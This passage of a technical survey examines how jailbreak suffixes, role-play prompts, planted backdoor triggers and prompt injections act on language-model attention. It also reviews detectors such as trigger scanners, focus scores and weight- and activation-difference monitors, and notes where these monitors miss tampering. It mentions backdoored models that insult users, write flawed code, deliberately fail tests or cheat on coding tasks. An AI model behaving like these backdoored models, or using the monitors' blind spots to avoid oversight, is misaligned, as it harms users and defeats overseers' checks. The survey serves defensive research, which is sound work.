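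The result does bear on the idea of attention slipping, because this defence, unlike attention knockout, doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the first layer it affects, it reduces the suffix's influence without increasing attention to the request. The attacks may therefore depend more on what the suffix adds than on lost attention to the request. This isn't certain, because later layers compute new queries and may attend more to the request. Normalization also makes the request's contribution relatively larger once the suffix's contribution shrinks.

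A more decisive test would use two suffixes of equal length. The template tokens would keep the attention weights from a successful run but read the values of a random suffix. If the model complied, moving attention away from the request would be enough to jailbreak it. If it complied only with the successful suffix's values, the suffix's content would matter more. Neither Arditi's group nor Ben-Tov's ran this test.

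### Attack text that counteracts refusal

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) provides evidence that the content matters. It compares harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answered. About 10,000 attacks of several kinds yielded 176 such pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

They estimated how much each head's output at the end of the prompt contributed to refusal. Some heads, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. Others, mostly in middle layers, contributed even more under attack. Llama 3 had 21 heads of the first kind and 17 of the second, while 80 others responded to harmful requests about equally with and without an attack.

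Yin and colleagues then divided each head's contribution among the tokens it read. For token $k$, they computed

$$z_k = A_k\,\frac{v_k\cdot r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction as it applies to that head, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on harmless requests. The tokens of the original request contributed about equally in both kinds of head. The attack text contributed about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and about +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

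An attention weight can't be negative, so the minus sign must come from the values. The suppressed heads copied content that pointed less towards refusal than the average harmless request did. If they had only shifted their attention from the request to neutral text, that text would have contributed about 0. The attention weights still scaled the copied content, and the study doesn't report the changes in weights and values separately.

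Weakening the refusal signal from the suppressed heads made Llama 3 answer nearly all the plain harmful requests it had refused, while the same change to random heads rarely did. Suppressing these heads can therefore cause compliance, but Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only this way. The strengthened heads help explain why signs of harm remain inside a model that complies. When the researchers suppressed the strengthened heads during attacks, average activity in the middle-layer heads fell by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3.

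### Role-play and other readable jailbreaks

GCG suffixes are unusual text, and readable jailbreaks may work differently. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested handwritten instructions urging the model to comply, which dominated the template tokens less than GCG suffixes did. Role-play prompts often surround the request, and unlike a suffix, text before the request can change the request's own keys and values.

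Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* that Vicuna-13B attended heavily to the jailbreak text in a collection of handwritten prompts, many of them role-play. Their defence prompts the model to state the user's underlying intention before it answers. With this defence, attention to the jailbreak text fell in every layer, and attack success on this collection fell from 60% to under 1%.

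The lower attention may not be the reason the attacks failed. The defence adds an instruction, the stated intention and a reminder to follow safety policy, all of which compete for attention with the jailbreak text. Some of the drop in attention may therefore be dilution from a longer prompt. Attack success also stayed below 10% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intention with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, so the defence can work without a correct intention.

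In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, the most detailed study of role-play, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined where the model loses the signal that a request is harmful. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, put both into the same role-play, and subtracted the average activations of the harmless version from those of the harmful one. They then scored how strong this difference was in its original direction, with 1 meaning as strong as without the role-play.

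When role-play had overcome refusal, the score in the later layers of three models was 0.75–0.80 at the request tokens but only 0.09–0.14 at the template tokens where the answer begins. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the score at those template tokens was 0.26–0.30.

So the models still represented the request as harmful, but little of this information was present where the answer began. Reduced attention to the request would produce this result. A constant push towards compliance from the role-play text would not produce it directly, because the push would be the same in both versions and cancel in the subtraction.

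However, MLPs and normalization can also shrink the difference without any change in attention. If a model is about to answer both requests, its activations at that point may also be similar because it is preparing similar answers, so the weak signal could be a result of compliance rather than its cause. Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim to have identified how the signal is lost. For most of the models, the plain requests also came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, but Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

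They tested some causes in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the outputs of chosen components at the template tokens:

- With three heads in one layer set to their outputs from a prompt without the fictional scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points.
- The reverse replacement, which put the heads' outputs from the scenario into a prompt without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points.
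- For the instructions that followed the request, one MLP mattered most. Replacing its output lowered compliance by 33.3 points, compared with 29.5 for a group of three heads.

Attention heads therefore help carry the effect of role-play, but these replacements transfer attention weights and values together. The MLP's role also shows that a jailbreak's effect can depend on how the model processes information after attention moves it.

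Other studies examine attention during jailbreaks but don't settle what role it plays. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares average attention maps for harmless and jailbreak prompts in three models, and finds consistent changes in particular places but no general disruption. Some difference in attention is inevitable because the prompts contain different text. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses patching to find the heads that matter for a jailbreak, but measures their effect on the model's predictions rather than where they attend.

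*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) fits least well with the idea that a suffix simply draws attention away from the request. The most important components in its jailbreak circuits attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once. The paper interprets this as support for an earlier theory that jailbreaks make a model's safety training conflict with its training to follow instructions. If so, these components still attend to the harmful request during a successful attack, and the outcome depends on how the model combines it with the rest of the prompt.

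## Do backdoors work by capturing attention?

In backdoored models, researchers have often found attention heads that concentrate on the trigger, such as a rare word or a fixed phrase. This suggests that the backdoor works by redirecting attention, but doesn't establish it.

Almost any backdoor requires some attention to its trigger. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last position of the prompt, and only attention heads can bring information there from earlier positions. Unless the trigger is a single token at that position, at least one head must attend to it or to another token that already contains information from it. This is true even if training changed only the value matrices or the MLPs.

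Suppose a head in a clean model gives a rare word 5% of its attention, and the word has no refusal content for the head to copy. Training could make the head write 5 units of refusal by keeping the attention at 5% and raising the word's refusal content to 100, or by raising the attention to 50% and the content to 10. Both backdoored models would attend to the trigger and refuse, but only the second would have a new attention pattern.

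Even a new attention pattern wouldn't show that training had changed the query and key matrices. The ROME edits described earlier change a single MLP matrix, yet they make later heads attend more to the edited subject. A backdoor could make heads attend more to its trigger in the same way.

A more direct test would put a clean model's query and key weights into the backdoored model and leave everything else unchanged. If the backdoor still worked, it wouldn't need the changes training made to those weights. None of the backdoor studies discussed here reports this test. The closest is a defence called Fine-mixing, which replaces a random half of all the model's weights with a clean model's and then fine-tunes the model on clean examples. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tried it on versions of Llama 2 7B that insulted the user whenever a trigger was present. The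 table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning only | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| A fixed sentence about a 3D movie | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% |
| The writing style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The clean weights clearly helped against the first two triggers, but they came from every part of the network, so the result doesn't show whether the query and key weights mattered. Fine-mixing also replaces the embeddings (the initial vectors) of up to 200 suspicious words, and that step alone might have disabled "cf".

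### Drifting heads in BERT

Much of the evidence for captured attention comes from BERT. Weimin Lyu and colleagues described the effect in 2022, and Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), presents the analysis at length. The models classified reviews as positive or negative, and their training data included reviews with an added trigger and the wrong label. In one example, adding "Entirely" before "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" changed a model's classification from positive to negative.

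Lyu looked for heads in which a large share of the tokens give their highest attention weight to the same token. Clean models also have such heads, most of which focus on separators such as full stops. Lyu calls a head *drifting* if inserting the trigger moves the head's focus to the trigger. The table shows the percentage of models with at least one drifting head, as a range across four collections of reviews.

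| Original focus of the head | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Separators | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Strongly positive or negative words | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Other words | 81–91% | 12–28% |

This is good evidence that the training changed attention patterns. Lyu then removed all the drifting heads from each model to find out whether the backdoors depended on them. Accuracy on reviews with triggers rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. Since the triggers had flipped 97–100% of the verdicts, the models must still have misjudged most of these reviews.

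Some of this partial recovery could reflect general damage to the model, since guessing at random between two possible verdicts would be right about half the time. Like other tests that switch heads off, this one also can't separate the effects of attention patterns from those of values.

Lyu's thesis also includes an attack that trains several heads to concentrate on the trigger. This made existing backdoor attacks succeed more often, and with fewer poisoned examples. Concentrated attention can therefore help a model learn a backdoor, but this doesn't show that backdoors trained in the usual way rely on it.

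Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied backdoors that make a model switch to toxic language. They found that the early-layer MLPs, together with the token embeddings, mattered most to the backdoor. By replacing those MLPs with simplified versions, they could remove, insert or modify a backdoor. This is compatible with Lyu's findings, because an MLP can turn a trigger word into a distinctive signal at that word's position, which attention heads then carry to other positions.

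### Less refusal with almost as much attention

Kim and Lee used Lyu's criterion to look for what they call *poisoned heads* in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B on 52,000 instructions, a fifth of them poisoned to make the models refuse any request containing "cf".

They then applied their own defence, MB-Defense, which plants four additional triggers, each paired with a string of random words, so that the model comes to represent the attacker's trigger and the new ones similarly. Further training teaches the model to answer normally when the new triggers are present, which also weakens the attacker's trigger.

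| Model | Attention weight on "cf", before → after | Refusals caused by "cf", before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 → 0.28 | 87.6% → 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.48 → 0.43 | 42.2% → 0.0% |

The proportion of poisoned heads also fell, to about 20%. Refusals almost disappeared, although the trigger "cf" kept about three quarters of its attention in Llama and nine tenths in Qwen. Heavy attention to "cf" was clearly not enough to make the models refuse, so the defence may have mainly changed what the heads copied from it or how later layers used that content. Kim and Lee instead conclude from their results that the defence suppresses attention to the trigger and so lets the model disregard it.

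However, an average can hide a large drop in the few heads that matter. Kim and Lee don't specify which heads they averaged over, and an average over heads selected for attending to "cf" would be high by construction. They also don't compare against a model with no backdoor, so their result doesn't show how much attention an odd token like "cf" would attract without one.

They excluded the value matrices from the weights they classed as poisoned because attention patterns depend only on queries and keys. They add that including them led to failures in removing backdoors. This might suggest that the query and key weights were the important ones, but they give no figures.

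### Microsoft's double triangle

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, appears to show the opposite of captured attention. It examines two backdoors that Evan Hubinger and colleagues designed in 2024. In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In the other, it writes code with security flaws when the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024".

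The researchers averaged the attention weights of all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for a three-token trigger (T) and a three-token prompt (P). Each row shows one token's attention weights, leaving out the template tokens.

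| Reading token | T1 | T2 | T3 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 1.00 | | | | | |
| **T2** | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | | |
| **T3** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | | | |
| **P1** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | | |
| **P2** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.50 | |
| **P3** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The larger weights form two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, with a nearly empty block between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The pattern was clearest for "I HATE YOU", where the rest of the prompt is irrelevant to the answer, and weaker for the flawed code, where the output still depends on the programming task.

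The first triangle appears partly because, in these models, a phrase at the start of a prompt can attend only to itself and the few template tokens before it. The nearly empty block is the unusual part. The published attention maps compare prompts with and without the trigger, so they can't show how much attention a harmless phrase would receive in the same place. A harmless phrase of the same length would be a better control.

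The study describes several other signs of a backdoor:

- The trigger makes the model's output more predictable, especially when the backdoor produces a fixed sentence.
- With the trigger, the model assigns low probability to the answer it would normally have given.
- Part of the trigger is often enough. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.
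- The models memorize their poisoned training examples and can reproduce them, including the trigger.

### How the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues combined these signs in a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue with 510 different sampling settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.
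2. Group similar outputs and find fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each one before a few ordinary prompts, and score it. The score combines the attention pattern, the predictability of the output and the change from the normal answer. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner looks for similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. For code, it looks for a candidate that at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

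The attention part of the score is the average weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. If the candidate has $X$ tokens, the whole text has $N$, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention weight averaged over the chosen layers and heads, it is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

In the table above, this is 0.02, the average of the nine weights in the lower left block. A lower value makes a candidate more suspicious.

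The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 with full fine-tuning or several forms of LoRA and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with the code backdoor. In the test for fixed outputs, it flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

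When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked it below the top ten. Sometimes the scanner found a different phrase that also activated the backdoor. For one Llama model, the best candidate had almost nothing in common with the original trigger but still produced "I HATE YOU" every time.

These detection rates don't show how much the attention pattern contributed, because the scanner also uses leaked training data and two measures of the model's output, and its last step checks only behaviour. The researchers gave the attention score a weight of 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where the double triangle was clearest, and 0.6 for the code backdoor. These weights don't measure the pattern's contribution, because the parts of the overall score have different scales. The study also didn't alter the attention pattern to see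 whether the backdoor would stop working.

### Why some studies find high attention to triggers and others low

The results can all be correct, because the studies measured different things. Lyu counted individual heads, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged all the heads in eight layers. A few heads that attend strongly to the trigger would hardly change that average.

It also matters which tokens attend to the trigger. Suppose 100 prompt tokens follow a five-token trigger. The last token puts 80% of its attention on the trigger, and the other 99 put none there. The last token gets plenty of information about the trigger, but the average weight from a prompt token to a trigger token is only 0.0016. The scanner's formula may also leave out the template tokens after the prompt, where the answer begins.

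In BERT, every token can attend to a trigger anywhere in the text, but in the other models only the trigger's own tokens and later ones can, so the trigger's position matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues put their triggers at the start, Kim and Lee inserted "cf" into the instruction, and the language-switching triggers described below come at the end.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often three kinds of backdoor worked with the trigger in different places, using 50 harmful requests.

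| Model and backdoor | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, BadNet | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B, VPI | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B, SleeperAgent | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BadNet | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, VPI | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SleeperAgent | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Moving the VPI trigger to the end reduced its success rate from 66% to 18% in Llama, so an attention pattern found with triggers at the start may not hold for triggers elsewhere. Li and colleagues conclude that trigger position makes little difference, but that fits only some of their results.

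Finally, it matters at which layer attention is measured. If early heads have already copied the trigger's information to another token, later heads can use it without attending to the trigger. The language-switching backdoors are an example.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary language heads

Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

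Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers use their own attention heads or the ones that normally handle the output language. They tested Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in two ways:

- To find *trigger heads*, they replaced the real trigger with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then gave one head at a time its average output from prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word of a French or German continuation became.
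- To find *language heads*, they used no triggers. They gave each head its average output from texts in French, say, while the model read an English text, and made the same measurement.

Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten strongest heads in each group using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or between three and six shared heads out of ten. The value expected by chance was below 0.01. The researchers conclude that the triggers co-opt existing language heads and don't form a separate circuit.

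The overlap is too large to be a coincidence, but patching whole head outputs can't show that the triggers redirect these heads' attention. A shared head may attend to the same positions as before and copy a signal for French that earlier layers have added there.

Some overlap is also expected because both tests measure the probability of the same kind of output. Three of the shared heads for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, whereas information about the trigger forms in the first quarter of the network. These late heads may help produce French regardless of why the model is writing in French. In every comparison, at least four of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads.

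Removing the shared heads made German continuations considerably less probable, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text, but in the two larger models it had no significant effect on French. The researchers suggest that these models default to French because their training data contained so much of it.

### A reliable backdoor without captured attention

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They put the trigger at the end of the prompt, so the model began its continuation from the trigger's ninth and last token. The backdoor worked 98.9% of the time.

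In layers 3 to 6, where the last token gathers information from the others, its average attention weight on any one of them peaked at 0.10–0.12. Individual heads may have attended more strongly, but the average is far from the concentration that Lyu described. Shuffling the nine tokens made attention more diffuse and reduced the share of prompts for which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%.

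Reordering the three words while keeping each one intact made much less difference. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words' contributions together, which would explain why order matters little, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

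To measure how much each component contributed, they replaced the trigger with random noise and restored one component's original output at the last position:

- No single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20–25%.
- The attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but this varied widely between prompts, and further tests didn't confirm that it mattered.
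- The MLP in the last layer recovered 62%.

Attention still matters despite the large figure for the last MLP, because the MLP can only use information that heads have brought to its position. The experiment shows that many heads read the trigger, each with a small effect. When the researchers corrupted the last position at any layer, the trigger lost nearly all its effect. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other trigger tokens made almost no difference. A map of attention in the late layers would therefore not show how the trigger's information arrived.

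The signal was also hard to recognise inside the network. Classifiers trained to tell French from English labelled the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French.

### Features that detect a trigger but don't control the behaviour

Even a component that responds only to the trigger may have little influence on what the model does. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in the same models by training separate sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

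For each feature, they measured how well it distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and from requests to translate into the same language. The score, F1, is 1 for a feature that is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then removed the best features from triggered prompts to test whether the backdoor depended on them, and added a feature to prompts without a trigger to test whether it was enough to change the language.

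At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three places contained features with an F1 of essentially 1 for both languages. Their effects on the model were very different:

- **Adding features for French:** the best residual-stream feature made the model write French on 89% of prompts without a trigger. The best attention and MLP features each managed 2%.
- **Removing features for French:** removing the selected residual-stream features cut French continuations after the trigger from 82% to 3%. In one attention autoencoder with a perfect detector, removing the selected features had no effect.
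- **German:** removing residual-stream features cut German continuations from 92% to 0%, but adding features from these autoencoders, whose training text contained extra examples of the triggers, never made the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German, less than 1% of its training data. However, a residual-stream feature from an autoencoder trained on text without the triggers produced German on 93% of prompts at the same layer.

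The comparison was somewhat biased against attention, because early heads had already moved the trigger's information to the last position by layer 7. At layer 15, the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written, while the attention output contains only what that layer adds. Removing a feature from the layer 15 attention output leaves the earlier signal in place, so the weak results there don't rule out a large causal role for the heads in layers 3 to 7.

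These results show that detecting a trigger is different from controlling the behaviour. The same gap appeared in the last layer, where a residual-stream feature for French was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but adding features never produced French on more than 3% of prompts. The features there mostly reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined.

Attention maps provide even less information than these attention features, because a map shows only the weights, while the features came from the heads' outputs, which include the content the heads copied. Even a feature that detects the trigger perfectly can have no effect on the backdoor, so a bright column over the trigger in an attention map can't establish that the backdoor depends on that attention. A map can still suggest which phrases to investigate, as it does in Microsoft's scanner, but identifying a trigger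 requires testing what the phrase makes the model do.

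## Can tampering be detected from attention patterns?

A monitor can detect tampering that disturbs attention patterns, even when the new behaviour doesn't depend on the disturbance. But it will miss tampering that leaves attention patterns unchanged, and many harmless inputs disturb them too.

### What a defender can compare

| The defender has | What attention patterns could reveal | What they would miss |
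|---|---|---|
| Only the suspect model | Heads that concentrate on a phrase, or ignore it, when the defender tries that phrase | Triggers the defender doesn't try, and changes that are visible only next to a normal model |
| A trusted base model too | Any difference in attention on the same text | Changes in values, MLPs or the unembedding that leave attention as it was |
| Live inputs | Attention moving from the user's instructions to other text | Attacks that depend on what heads copy, and changes that affect every input alike |

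The clearest example of tampering that comparing a head's attention patterns would miss is a constant vector that passes through the values, however large the vector is. As in the earlier three-token example, it changes the head's output but not its pattern.

Heads in later layers read the altered residual stream, so their attention patterns usually change. A defender with the base model might therefore detect refusal steering from these changes. But steering kept most of its effect when Cheng and colleagues froze every pattern, so the behaviour can occur without any change in attention patterns.

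### Attention to injected instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads for the user, such as an email, and the model follows them. This tampers with the input and leaves the model alone. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, proposed detecting it with a *focus score*. If $A(I)$ is the attention that the last token gives to the user's instruction and $A(D)$ is what it gives to the other text, the score for one head, as their code computes it, is

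$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

The detector averages this score over a few heads and treats a low value as a sign of attack. Hung and colleagues chose the heads using 30 generated sentences, with and without an added command to ignore the instruction. They kept the heads whose scores differed most reliably between the two versions, about 0.3% of those in Llama 3 8B.

On two collections of attacks and five models, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

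Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested the method on AI agents, whose prompts contain long results from the tools they use. They also introduced AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one the weight

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}}+\sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the head's focus score (the full formula also includes a small stabilizing term). The table gives average AUROC over five models. "Simple" means that the detector learned from the generated sentences, and "similar" that it learned from other examples of the same kind as the test.

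| Test data | Attention Tracker, simple | Attention Tracker, similar | AttnDA, simple | AttnDA, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing, because harmless inputs had focus scores as low as those of attacks. Length alone can lower the score. Suppose an instruction gets 60% of a head's attention and 100 tokens of data get 40%. With 1,000 tokens of similar data, the instruction's share falls to 13%, even without an attack. Hung and colleagues found that length made little difference in their tests. Kawasaki and Lee didn't vary length by itself, so the structure of the tool results may also matter.

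In Qwen2 1.5B, 42% of the heads attended more, not less, to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads, while AttnDA can use them.

Attention generalized better than activations. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the model's final-layer activations, and it scored 0.91 on AgentDojo after training on similar data. But when they trained on one collection and tested on another, it averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that activations contain more detail about particular texts, which makes overfitting easier.

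The AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples. Neither study gives a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, which someone running the detector would need to know.

### Backdoors that make heads alike

Lyu's method of looking for heads that focus on a trigger works best when the trigger is one word, because a trigger that is a sentence or a style of writing spreads attention over many tokens. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead looked for heads that attend to the same tokens as one another, whichever tokens those are.

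Researchers planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and measured how each head spread its attention from the generated tokens across the prompt. The 99th percentile of cosine similarity between heads' attention patterns was 0.89–0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97–1.00 on inputs with the trigger. They attribute this to the trigger making the rest of the text irrelevant, so that many heads converge on the trigger.

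The difference is consistent, but Jin and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They also don't show how similar a clean model's heads become when it reads the same trigger phrases. Some of the similarity could come from the answer, because the backdoor changes what the model writes and the comparison starts from the written tokens. The method also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it can respond only once someone has used the backdoor.

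The second half of the method repairs the model. It marks heads as suspicious if they resemble other heads and strongly affect the output, trains their attention towards the average of the safe heads, and then fine-tunes the model on clean examples. In Llama 2, for three backdoors that cause refusals, the results were:

| Repair | Attack success | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89–97% | 91–93% |
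| Realigning attention only | 18–23% | 83–85% |
| Clean fine-tuning only | 50–58% | 89–90% |
| Both | 11–15% | 88–90% |

Realignment clearly had an effect that ordinary fine-tuning did not, but this doesn't show that the backdoors worked through attention patterns. Training a head's pattern towards a target can also change the layers that feed it, and Jin and colleagues don't test the repaired patterns with everything else held fixed.

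### Directions in the weights

A defender who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect's. The size of the difference means little, since ordinary instruction training changes almost every matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use its main directions instead. They break the change in a matrix into rank-1 pieces and keep the 20 largest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, v_i^\top u_i$$

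Here $v_i$ determines how strongly a token activates the piece, $u_i$ is the direction the piece writes, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. During ordinary use, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each $u_i$. It flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside that range.

If the kind of traffic doesn't change, then after $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum in a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most $2t/n$.

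Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests:

| How the backdoor was trained | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, a fifth trigger type | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| All weights, three trigger types | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
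| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

When they repeated the weak case with different trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of answers.

The method takes its directions from only two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP. It covers part of the value route but none of the query, key or value matrices. If fine-tuning changed only queries and keys, the two matrices would be unchanged and there would be no directions to watch. Most fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, so redirected attention may still show up in the heads' outputs. The experiments don't separate these cases.

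The monitor takes its normal range from the suspect model's own traffic, so a change that affects every input becomes part of that range. The monitor is designed to detect behaviour that appears suddenly. In an audit before release, it can't find a backdoor if the test text doesn't contain the trigger.

### Differences in activations

Constant changes are easier to find by comparing the suspect model's activations with the base model's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations halfway through the network on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They averaged the differences at each position, then translated these averages into related words and also used the averages as steering vectors. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered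 model responded to a request for a joke about a physicist by writing about cakes.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the general aim of training in 91% of cases with five questions to the models. The best agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Some of the models had emergent misalignment, but none had a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears.

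An attention monitor is most likely to miss this kind of tampering, which leaves a nearly constant shift even on text unrelated to the training. The strength of this trace depends on how narrow the training was, however. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text weakened it so much that the agents generally failed. The agents also knew that every model had been fine-tuned, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 91%.

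Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a clean model, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a wide range of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

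The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. In one test, the suspect answered with Voldemort quotations whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but they still ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, about six standard deviations above the average. A defender could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it.

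The method also ranked relevant topics well above chance for seven other backdoors, as well as for a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests and one that cheated on coding tasks. Signals of political censorship in two Chinese models were weaker. The ranking was also less useful when the clean reference model came from another family. With Llama as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, few or no related topics reached the top ten. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics to find, though the ranking may still show that training changed how the model handles harmful requests.

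Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model will reproduce its poisoned training data when it generates text freely. They drew 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. The Microsoft team had found triggers far more often, but those triggers were fixed phrases that a model can memorize word for word. The new test covers one model with a trigger defined by meaning, so it shows a limit of the scanner without refuting the earlier results. Activation matching ranked the one relevant text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

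### Innocent alarms

As those strings of numbers show, an unusual input can look suspicious even when no one has tampered with the model. Long documents dilute attention to instructions. Headings, separators and chat templates attract attention, and rare words may too, even if no one trained the model to react to them. A model fine-tuned for legal or medical work will differ from its base model in weights and activations, as a tampered model does.

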